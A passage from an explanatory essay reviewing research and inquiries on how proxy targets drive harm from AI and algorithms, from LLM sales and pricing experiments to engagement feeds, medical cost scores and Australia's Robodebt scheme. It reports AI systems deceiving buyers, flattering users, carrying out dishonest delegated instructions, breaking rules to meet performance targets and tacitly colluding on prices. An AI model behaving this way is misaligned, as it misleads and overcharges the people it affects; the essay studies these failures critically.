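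Some of the headline pairs also combine results from different experiments. El and Zou pair a 14.0% rise in deception with a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain came from training Llama on choices alone, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. For the election task, they pair Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches hardly fit the idea of a bargain that trades honesty for sales, because they won barely more often after training, but GPT-4o flagged 40% to 57% more of them.

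The checks were crude. The disinformation check flagged messages containing a number that was missing from the source. It could catch a post that raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, but it could also flag a true figure or miss a false claim without numbers. The populism check flagged phrases such as "fight for the people", which a candidate may use sincerely. When El and Zou labelled 100 messages by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o on 88.

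Some of the results depended on the simulated audience. In the main experiment, its members had short biographies, some taken from film characters such as Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populist language rose again, by 18.0% and 19.3% on average. Disinformation in speeches did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

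El and Zou also asked 38 people to compare pitches by Llama before and after training. The participants preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The statistical test treated all 925 answers as independent, although each person gave about 24 of them, so the result is less certain than its tiny *p*-value suggests. Still, the preference rate closely matches that of the simulated customers.

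Deception cannot explain most of Llama's success, because its rate of misrepresentation rose by 0.3 percentage points while its share of wins rose by about 6. Even if every extra misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, the effect would be far too small. Customers must have mostly liked something else about the writing, and the extra false claims look like a by-product. The training rewarded persuasion but not accuracy, much like the bonus for speed in the multitask model.

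A developer can block such training. When El and Zou tried to retrain GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the company's safety system rejected the election task but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

### Flattery and repeat custom

Unlike the buyers in *Moloch's Bargain*, who judged text about a product, people who ask a chatbot for personal advice judge text about themselves, and they may prefer an answer that is bad for them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared people who talked through a conflict using a sycophantic model, which flatters users and takes their side, with people who used a non-sycophantic one.

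Users of the flattering model were less willing to try to repair the conflict. They also trusted it more, rated its answers more highly and said they were more likely to use it again. Its answers mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to address that person's point of view. This may explain why its users were less willing to make up, although the comparison was exploratory. The effects appeared across a broad population, not only among lonely or technically naive users.

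A developer that chooses between two versions of a chatbot by users' ratings, or by how many users return, would therefore tend to choose the flattering one. Both measures are proxies for how much the chatbot helps. They miss some of the harm to the user, who cannot easily tell that the advice was one-sided. They also miss all of the harm to the other person in the quarrel (an externality), since that person never rates the answer.

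The experiments measured what people intended to do, so some who felt less like apologising may still have apologised the next day. They also didn't test whether companies respond to this incentive, though OpenAI had to withdraw an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025.

### Delegating the dishonest part

An employer who wants a dishonest result usually needs an employee willing to produce it. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) examined what happens when people instead instruct a machine to do tasks in which they could earn more by cheating.

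*Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, an earlier version of the study, reports that people asked for more cheating when they set the machine a general goal or chose the examples it learned from than when they gave it an explicit rule. To cheat with an explicit rule, they had to spell out the lie. This happened both when people chose to delegate and when they had to, so it cannot have come only from dishonest people choosing to use the machine.

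Köbis and colleagues also let people write instructions in ordinary language, some for language models and some for other people. They did not always request more cheating from the models than from people. But when an instruction was fully dishonest, the models were far more likely than the human recipients to carry it out. A prohibition written for the specific task reduced the models' compliance with dishonest instructions but usually did not end it.

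The machine follows instructions too readily, unlike the agent in the usual principal–agent problem, so the public loses the protection that an employee's refusal can provide. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, points out that people already use AI to screen job applicants and fill out tax forms. A manager who tells such a system only to minimise the tax bill can benefit from its cheating without asking it to cheat.

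### Agents with performance targets

Companies also give performance targets to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) tested 12 language models in 40 simulated workplaces where a target conflicted with an ethical, legal or safety rule.

Each scenario had two versions. In the first, the instructions directly demanded a particular result. In the second, the agent was under pressure to meet a performance target, and any decision to break a rule was its own. Comparing the two helps separate excessive obedience from misconduct that the agent chooses as a means to an end. The second version is closer to what a company would face if it set an ambitious target without foreseeing that meeting it would require breaking a rule.

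Rates of violation ranged from 0.0% to 62.8%, and most of the models broke the rules in at least a quarter of the tests. All of the models faced the same targets, so the differences must come from how their developers built and trained them. A performance target can lead an agent to break the rules, but at least one developer had produced a model that did not do so in these tests. The benchmark does not measure how often real companies set targets that conflict so directly with the rules.

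### How prices can rise without an agreement

In the two-developer game, outsiders suffered because the companies competed, but when companies set prices, outsiders suffer if the companies stop competing. Competition law deals with this mainly by forbidding rivals to agree on prices, but pricing programs may be able to keep prices high without an agreement.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) uses a simple market in which two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. If each firm chooses its best price given the other's, both charge the competitive price of 1.47 and earn about 22 per period. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.92 and earn about 34 from each.

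Now suppose both sellers charge 1.92 and one cuts its price to 1.66. Under the demand formula, the seller that cuts its price earns about 41 in that period and its rival earns about 20. If the game ended there, the cut would be profitable. But if the rival responds by charging 1.47, the first seller's best reply is to charge 1.47 as well, and both then earn 22 instead of 34. The cut brings in an extra 7 once and costs about 12 in each period of the price war that follows. A seller that expects retaliation will leave its price alone, even if the two firms have never communicated.

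Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that simple pricing programs consistently learned by trial and error to charge more than the competitive price. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the immediate and later profit from each choice. When one program cut its price, the other punished it by cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to high prices. This also happened when the firms had different costs, when demand was uncertain and when there were more than two sellers.

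Later work has confirmed the high prices but cast doubt on the explanation. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) repeated the experiment and found that a price cut lasting one period lost money in 92% of pairs. However, the best possible departure from the high price, calculated against each rival's fixed strategy, raised profits by 17.5% on average. The programs kept their prices high because they had never tried this more profitable strategy. When programs from separate runs met each other, their coordination fell by 80%, so most of what they had learned worked only with the partner they had trained with.

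*Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports a distinction that Calvano and colleagues later drew between two kinds of collusion. Collusion is "genuine" if threats of punishment sustain it, and "spurious" if the programs have not learned that undercutting would be profitable. Customers overpay in both cases, but a regulator who tested only for threats would miss the spurious kind. Programs that cannot make threats can also raise prices. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), much simpler programs did so by estimating demand from a faulty model and then choosing the price that looked best under that model.

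Q-learning also may not have mattered much outside the laboratory. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of the field, found little evidence that companies commonly use it. The laboratory results also depend on technical details, such as whether the programs update at the same time, and in one study collusion disappeared when the programs experimented enough.

### Prices set by language models

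Language models remove one practical obstacle because they can set prices without long training in a particular market. Fish and colleagues had two agents based on GPT-4 compete for 300 periods. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices, along with its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. The agents could communicate only through their prices. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation.

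Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated the instruction to avoid anything that would "undermine profitability". The other included a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. Agents given the first version could already state, when asked, that lower prices sell more, so the wording must have changed what they focused on.

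Of the 239 sentences in the agents' notes that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the experiment and replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars. The agent then charged more, by about 5% of a monopolist's markup, while notes about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. The procedure also erased the agent's other notes, so the test was imperfect, but the opposite effects of the two kinds of note suggest that their content mattered.

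The tendency persisted in a newer model. In February 2026, agents based on GPT-5.2 with the first instructions charged 1.79 on average, a little more than two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reported a weaker result with the cheaper DeepSeek-V3.1. With the first instructions, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the second instructions, the average price was below the competitive level.

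A shopkeeper could therefore raise prices at customers' expense without intending to. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, and it answered that it would not. But shopkeepers also have an incentive to mention undercutting in their agents' instructions, which works in customers' favour. When agents with different instructions competed, both charged above the competitive price, but the one whose instructions mentioned undercutting earned more.

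Differences between sellers can weaken collusion further. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used agents based on DeepSeek-R1. Two patient agents, told to consider profits far into the future, charged 22% more than the competitive price. The excess fell to 10% when one of the agents considered only short-term profits, and to 7% when one had less data about its competitor's past prices. When both agents considered only short-term profits, they charged the competitive price. Three patient agents charged 36% more than the competitive price, but the excess fell to 11% with four agents and 3% with five.

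One difference between sellers, model size, did not help customers. When a larger model competed with a smaller one, the larger set a high price and the smaller followed, and the excess was 21%. Differences between sellers protect customers only if they make it harder for the sellers to coordinate.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most ordinary learning programs ended up near the competitive price, though those that learned only from their own profits could take millions of periods to get there. Language model agents kept prices high when they saw the full history of both sellers' prices and posted a new price every period. When two agents instead saw only summaries and issued a range of prices with probabilities for the next 25 or 50 periods, prices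 moved towards the competitive level.

Someone who inspected only the model and its instructions could therefore miss what determined the price. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an audit must also cover how the seller deploys the agent, including what data it sees and how often it acts.

Garra also tested three ways to bring prices down. A warning in the instructions helped but left some prices above the competitive level. Deducting expected damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to that level, even with the instructions that had encouraged high prices. The damages grew with the overcharge, which matters because in the theory behind the test, a fixed fine alone does not change the price that a cartel eventually settles on. Adding a third seller that chose prices at random worked best.

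### From the laboratory to the market

The simulated customers in *Moloch's Bargain* could not return a product, complain about it or warn a friend. El and Zou acknowledge that real users know things from outside the conversation and may punish false claims, which could reduce the problem. But people may soon leave some of their shopping to AI assistants. Sellers would then be writing for language models, and the simulation would resemble the market more closely than a survey of people would.

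The size of the models also limits the result. An 8-billion-parameter model may claim that a smartwatch case is made of silicone because it is bad at keeping track of the description. With the same training, a larger model might make fewer such errors, or it might learn to make misleading claims that are harder to detect. El and Zou's experiment cannot show which would happen. This objection applies less to the pricing results, since high prices also appeared with GPT-5.2.

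The people who compared Llama's pitches earned $12 an hour and had little at stake, because they did not spend their own money on the products. More importantly, the training did not penalize the models for false claims, whereas a real seller can lose customers or face a lawsuit. This design is suited to testing whether rewards for persuasion can produce falsehoods, but it overstates the danger in markets where buyers or courts can detect deception and penalize the seller.

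The missing evidence on pricing is mostly about how companies use AI to set prices. Fish and colleagues name Delta and Virgin Atlantic among the airlines that have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI, but their experiment had two sellers, one product each and demand that followed a fixed formula. Real firms use different models, see different data and can overrule a program's price. Keppo and colleagues ran laboratory experiments partly because companies had started using language models for pricing so recently that there was little public data.

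## Measurements of deployed systems

Researchers have measured several systems in everyday use, most of them simpler than the language models in the laboratory experiments. In social media, petrol retailing and health care, software did roughly what its owners wanted, and much of the harm fell on other people. The researchers could not set the payoffs in these markets and often could not see the companies' data, so the quality of their evidence depends heavily on what they could compare.

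### What an engagement-based feed shows people

Social networks sell advertising, so they earn more when people stay longer. In 2023, Twitter (now X) ordered tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for at least two minutes. The company's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with this feed than with a chronological one, which shows the latest tweets from accounts they follow.

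*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two feeds for 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets each feed would have shown a user, who then rated all of them in random order. The table gives the results as percentages of political tweets.

| Political tweets that | Chronological feed | Engagement feed |
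|---|---|---|
| expressed anger | 52 | 62 |
| expressed hostility towards the opposing political side | 37 | 44 |
| made the reader feel worse about the other side | 34 | 38 |
| the reader did not want to see | 16 | 22 |

Both feeds came from the same user at the same moment, so differences between users cannot explain the gap. But more than a third of political tweets were already hostile in the chronological feed, which users had largely built themselves by choosing whom to follow. The algorithm raised that share by 7 percentage points. Users wanted to see 65% of all tweets in the engagement feed and 63% in the chronological feed, so they did not dislike the engagement feed as a whole. The mismatch with their wishes appeared only in political tweets.

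Engagement is therefore a poor proxy for what users want to read about politics, and platforms could ask them instead. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the collected tweets by users' stated preferences, hostility fell, but almost entirely because users saw fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. That harm falls on people other than the reader, so serving the reader better would not remove it. The re-sorting had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, and a platform would have far more.

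### Whether the feed changes opinions

People who feel worse about the other side after reading a tweet may feel that way for only a few minutes. The largest test of longer-lasting effects took place during the 2020 US election, when academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. The switch changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or their hostility towards supporters of the opposing party (affective polarisation).

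That experiment measured what happens when people stop using an algorithm that has already shaped their feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of both starting and stopping. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

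Turning the algorithm off had no measurable effect on political opinions, which was also the result at Meta. Turning it on for people who had been using the chronological feed made them more conservative on several questions. For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People switched to the algorithm also began to follow more conservative activists. A user who later turns the algorithm off still follows those accounts, which could explain why the effect doesn't reverse.

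The explanation is less certain than the effect. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, which they had chosen over the default. They were older, better educated and more interested in news than the others. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and still found the asymmetry, but people who choose their own settings may also react differently to new content in ways the surveys did not measure.

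Neither change affected polarisation. Two other experiments reduced it, but with rankings that no platform had chosen. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a language model to find posts on X that expressed partisan hostility or contempt for democratic rules. For a week, they moved such posts down the feeds of some of the 1,256 participants and added more to the feeds of others. Participants rated their warmth towards the other party on a 100-degree scale. Those who saw fewer of the posts became about 2 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more became about 2.5 degrees colder.

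In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 election. They assigned 9,386 people to the normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, which promoted material such as constructive comments or posts likely to interest both parties. Over about six months, the alternatives together reduced polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations, a very small amount. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. The new feeds did not measurably improve well-being or knowledge of the news, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

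People shown a less divisive feed spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Such a feed may therefore do little harm to a platform's business, and on X it might help. However, Stray and colleagues could alter feeds only in desktop browsers, and Facebook would have to judge whether losing 22 seconds a day per user was worth a benefit that mostly went to others.

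It is also unclear how much of X's political tilt comes from the pursuit of engagement. Elon Musk's tweets appeared 1,387 times in the engagement feeds that Milli and colleagues collected and 151 times in the chronological ones. The news outlet Platformer alleged at the time that Twitter had altered its code to promote him, which Musk denied. But an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before he bought the company. An owner's preferences and a commercial objective can produce the same feed, so outsiders who see only the feed cannot tell how much each contributed.

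### Petrol stations that price by algorithm

Petrol station owners install pricing software to raise profits, and drivers pay for any increase in prices. Such software became widely available in Germany in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) examined what happened to stations' margins, the difference between what they charge for fuel and what they pay for it.

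No public record showed which stations had bought the software, so Assad and colleagues looked for sudden, lasting changes in how a station set its prices. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software became widely available. Stations also chose whether to adopt the software, and if they did so when business was already improving, their margins would have risen anyway. To reduce this problem, they used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by each station, since headquarters is less likely to be responding to one station's local conditions.

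Margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with local competitors. The most informative results come from places with exactly two stations. In the 2020 version of the study, Assad and colleagues found that average margins in these markets did not change when only one station adopted, but rose by 28% when both did. That increase is in the margin, not the pump price, so a station making 8 cents on a litre would make about 2.2 cents more.

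In markets with two stations, a station's profits rose only when its rival had the software as well. This is what one would expect if the programs had stopped undercutting each other, as pairs of programs did in the laboratory. Better demand prediction is a less likely explanation, because it should also have helped stations without competitors and stations whose only rival lacked the software, and neither group gained. When both stations raise their prices, drivers cannot avoid the increase by switching between them.

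The study cannot show how the programs kept prices up, because the researchers did not see the code or instructions. Its method also assumes that when a head office introduced the software, it did not make another change that raised margins. To explain the results, such a change would have to raise margins only where every local rival had made it too, which is not very likely.

### Rents and shared data

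Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the German study, summarize it in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023). They also discuss a more familiar form of collusion, called hub-and-spoke, in which competitors coordinate through a shared supplier. In August 2024, the US Justice Department and eight states made a similar accusation in an antitrust suit against RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private data on their rents and vacancies, and that its software used the data to recommend higher rents to all of them.

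Economists disagree about how much pricing software added to tenants' rents. Calder-Wang and Kim (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, found that buildings using the software raised rents more than others in good times and lowered them more in bad times, as well-informed landlords would do without colluding. But they also found signs of coordination, which they estimated had added about $25 a month to the rent of an affected apartment. In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated the increase at $70 a month. Both figures compare actual rents with what landlords would have charged under competition, which can't be observed and has to be estimated with an economic model.

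In November 2025, the Justice Department proposed a settlement of its case against RealPage. The company would stop using competitors' private data to recommend current rents, and any private data it used to train its models would have to be at least a year old. It would pay no fine and admit no wrongdoing. In a separate suit by tenants, a group of landlords agreed to pay more than $141 million. Both settlements were reached without a trial, and neither establishes whether RealPage's software raised rents or by how much.

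The settlement also addresses only one way software can raise prices. German petrol stations must report their prices to a public database within minutes, so their programs could follow rivals' prices without sharing private data. A ban on pooling such data would not have affected them.

### Medical bills as a measure of need

Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and easier access to appointments. Places are limited, and software helps choose who gets them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used piece of this software at a large teaching hospital. The manufacturer had designed it to predict each patient's medical costs in the coming year, and the hospital used the prediction as a proxy for how much help the patient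 needed.

Two hypothetical patients, Anna and Beth, each have four chronic illnesses. Anna sees her doctors regularly and will cost $10,000 next year. Beth finds it harder to get time off work and her doctors order fewer tests, so she will cost $8,200. A third patient, Carl, has three illnesses and good access to care, and will cost $9,500. If the programme takes everyone above $9,000, Anna and Carl get in and Beth does not. The software predicted all three costs perfectly, but it excluded Beth because people spend less on her care.

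In the hospital's records, this happened mainly to Black patients, who cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Black people made up 17.7% of the patients above the threshold, but Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the share would have been 46.5% if equally sick patients had had equal chances.

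Cost was an understandable proxy because insurers already hold billing records, whereas health is harder to define and record. The insurance contracts covering the patients in the study also rewarded the hospital for keeping total costs down, so predicting costs was useful in itself. But making the system fairer did not require sacrificing accuracy. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict a combination of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients at the same score fell by 84%. The manufacturer's cooperation suggests that it had not been protecting a profitable bias, and may simply have had little reason to look for one.

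The researchers had unusually good access to the software's scores, the data that went into them and the patients' medical records, which let them trace the disparity to the choice of what the software should predict. They did not measure whether patients like Beth became sicker because they missed the programme.

### Denials of care after hospital

The evidence is much weaker in a better-known dispute about health insurers. Medicare Advantage lets older Americans get their public health insurance through private companies. The government pays the insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer keeps more if it pays for less care. After a stroke or a broken hip, a patient may need weeks of post-acute care in a nursing or rehabilitation facility, which the insurer usually has to approve in advance.

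In October 2024, the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, based on documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealthcare, the largest, refused 10.9% of requests for post-acute care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. Over the same period, it automated more of its reviews and used naviHealth, a subsidiary whose software predicts how long a patient will need care. The inquiry also found that insurers had considered how much money new tools could save them.

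The increase in denials is well documented, but the timing alone does not show that software caused it. Insurers relaxed their approval rules for part of 2020 because of the pandemic, so denials that year may have been unusually low. The mix of patients and requests may also have changed. These figures also count initial refusals to pay for a stay, whereas a program that predicts the length of a stay is most useful for deciding when to stop paying. Proving that software was responsible would require records of what it recommended for each patient, what the reviewer decided and what happened to similar patients whose cases were handled without it.

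More direct evidence of pressure on staff comes from the health news site STAT, which reported in 2023 that naviHealth had told its employees to keep patients' stays in nursing facilities within 1% of the length the software predicted. If so, the forecast had become a performance target, and an employee who thought a patient needed another week had a reason to stay silent. UnitedHealth has said the tool does not make coverage decisions and only helps staff and families plan care.

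Patients' families have sued the company and claimed that the software is wrong 90% of the time, based on the fact that about nine in ten appealed denials are overturned. But they also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, if an insurer denied 10,000 requests, 20 patients would appeal and about 18 would win. Those wins would show that some denials were wrong, but they would be almost no evidence about the 9,980 denials that weren't appealed. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, but many with equally strong cases may be too ill to try.

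### What incident databases can count

Studying many incidents together avoids relying on a few famous cases. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts a random sample of 200 incidents by how the harm came about. The sample comes from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of more than 1,200 cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Three of the categories cover intentional harm: systems designed to do harm, misuse, and attacks on systems. The other three are failures of the AI itself, failures of the people supervising it, and what Hoffmann calls integration harm, in which a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where it is used.

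AI failures, which include errors and biased results, contributed to 89 of the 200 incidents. Many involved software with a single purpose, such as facial recognition that led to wrongful arrests. At Starbucks, a scheduling program matched staff to the expected number of customers. It saved the company money, but workers' shifts changed at short notice and their incomes varied from week to week. Hoffmann classes this as integration harm, and it is also an externality.

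Incentives can also cause supervision to fail. The program NarxCare gives American patients a risk score for opioid misuse. Its maker says the score should only inform a doctor's decision. But many states require doctors to consult the system before prescribing, and in some, police can search its data without a warrant. Doctors may face an investigation for wrongly prescribing opioids, but usually not for wrongly refusing them. According to Hoffmann, doctors who fear losing their licences follow the score closely, and some patients in severe pain cannot get the drugs they need.

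Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to how capable a system is. Her cases show that simple systems can do serious damage, so rules that cover only the most advanced models will miss some of this damage. However, the cases cannot show how risk changes with capability, because the database does not record how often people used each system. Ten reports about a program that ran ten million times would suggest a lower risk than two reports about one that ran a thousand times.

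The reports are also an uneven selection. They come mostly from journalists, who write about what is striking or topical, so Hoffmann expects quiet integration harms to be under-represented. A 2-cent rise in the price of petrol, for example, would probably never enter the database, because no driver could identify the day it happened. One entry may cover a single event or thousands. In 48 of the 200 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary system or built a harmful one. Where a company's intentions were unclear, she generally assumed that the harm was unintentional, so the figures don't measure how often companies knowingly accepted a risk.

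### Effects, harms and access to data

Assigning people to a system at random is the best way to deal with confounding, in which some other difference produces the apparent effect. But randomly assigning individual users misses effects on the whole network. If a platform rewarded hostile posts less, people might write fewer of them, and even users with a chronological feed would then see fewer. Stray and colleagues expect a ranking to reduce polarisation more if a platform adopted it for everyone, but an experiment that changes the feeds of only a few thousand people cannot test this.

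Companies could run such tests, and they hold most of the data that outsiders have to guess. But a company that gives researchers access can influence what they study and can withdraw its help later. Gauthier and colleagues worked without X to avoid these concerns. As a result, they had to rely mostly on participants to report whether they had stayed on their assigned feed (about 85% said they had), and X could have changed its algorithm during the experiment without telling the researchers.

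A well-measured effect is not necessarily a harm. A driver who pays more for the same petrol is worse off by an amount that is easy to calculate. If a user of X becomes more conservative, whether this is bad depends on how the change came about and on contested views about politics. The objection that a private company should not shift people's opinions without their knowledge would apply equally to a shift to the left. The harm to the patients whom the hospital's software passed over depends on how many of them would have avoided an emergency or lived longer with the extra care, which is unknown.

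## Public inquiries into automated government decisions

The study of petrol margins could not show what the station owners had intended. Public inquiries can often establish intentions, because they can demand internal emails and question officials under oath. Inquiries in Australia and the Netherlands did this after government agencies had wrongly told large numbers of people to repay benefits. The officials responsible were under pressure to save money and to be seen to stop fraud, not to make a profit. Much of the harm from their mistakes fell on the people they accused.

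### How Robodebt created debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. Its software compared the income people had declared while on benefits with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. Recipients declared their earnings every fortnight, because the law bases each payment on what a person earned in that fortnight. Employers often reported only a total for the year. To compare the two, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the period, a method called income averaging.

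Suppose a worker earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the next 13. During those last 13 fortnights, she claims benefits and correctly declares no income. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year. The software divides this by 26 and attributes A$500 to every fortnight, including those when she had no work. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, she appears to have been overpaid by A$175 in each of the last 13 fortnights, or A$2,275 in all. The department adds a 10% penalty, which brings her debt to about A$2,500, although she was entitled to every payment.

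Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount all year, but people with steady earnings seldom need benefits for part of the year. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness at the later inquiry, explained in Austaxpolicy that the method works especially badly for students because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

For years before Robodebt, when the department investigated a mismatch between tax records and declared income, a compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year in this way. Under Robodebt, the department planned 866,857 reviews covering three past years, mostly online and with as little staff time as possible. The government adopted the plan in its 2015 budget, as the largest part of a package it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

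### The legal advice

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, gives the fullest account of what officials knew. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which handled welfare policy, warned that income averaging might not be consistent with the law. According to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, an official in the same department wrote that the method "does not accord with legislation".

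In February 2015, Human Services told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, agreed on 20 February that the two departments should work on the necessary changes. By 3 March, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal in which they wrote that no legislation was needed. They did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the government assessed income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

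The Royal Commission did not believe that anyone closely involved could have thought the plan had fundamentally changed in those few weeks. The number of reviews was the same, and estimated gross savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. A law to permit averaging would have had to change retrospectively the basis on which people had received their benefits, and would certainly have met opposition in parliament. By leaving averaging out, officials avoided that opposition and kept the savings in the budget.

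### Who had to prove what

The department wrote to recipients about the mismatch and told them to explain it online. If they did not reply or could not disprove the figures, the software averaged their income and calculated a debt. Some people had to find payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would use the website. Other recipients confirmed the employer's annual total without any warning that the department would then average it.

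Many people never saw the department's letters. According to Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her, Deanna Amato learned of her A$2,754 debt only after the government took her tax refund, because the department had been writing to an old address. Such cases were predictable, since only about 40% of recipients had made contact in trials in 2015. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system had a debt based on averaging, 99,404 people in all.

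This arrangement moved the work of investigation from the department to the recipients. The hours people spent tracing former employers were an externality, since they didn't appear in any budget. If someone gave up and paid a false debt, the department could count the money as a saving.

### How the scheme survived its critics

By January 2017, newspapers were running many stories about false debts. Social Services obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who supported averaging "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. The department gave this opinion to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, but held back the legal advice from 2014. When the Ombudsman pressed for that advice, officials handed it over but falsely said the scheme had since changed to meet the lawyers' concerns. The Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the system followed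 the law, and ministers used his report to answer critics for the next two years.

Recipients could also appeal to a tribunal, and several of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Human Services corrected those cases and continued averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, which made them easier to ignore. Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, told the University of Sydney (2023) that the tribunal dealt with only 0.05% of the unlawful debts.

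In August 2018, an outside law firm advised in a draft that the averaging method was not permissible. Social Services never asked for a final version. When a recipient named Amato went to the Federal Court in 2019, Human Services set about recalculating her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. It also asked the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, for advice. The Solicitor-General confirmed in September that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt. The government conceded the case that November and stopped relying on averages alone.

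The Australian government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. Overall, the scheme cost the government A$565.2 million, according to Eureka Street's *Robodebt*. Officials had therefore protected a forecast of savings that was a poor proxy for the money actually saved. The Royal Commission also heard from the mothers of young men who had killed themselves after receiving debts, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Australia's Robodebt scheme*. The commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

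The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. The anti-corruption commission concluded that Mark Withnell of Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the 2015 proposal, and that Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It did not refer either of them for prosecution, partly because key admissions would not be admissible in a criminal trial. It found that the other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct as the law defines it.

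These findings suggest that incentives were not the only cause. If the officials drafting the 2015 proposal had described averaging honestly, Cabinet would have had to choose between changing the law and giving up the savings. But the pressure to save money better explains why the departments disregarded the tribunal's rulings and left the 2018 advice in draft than two people's dishonesty does, because stopping at any point would have meant admitting that the savings did not exist.

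### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

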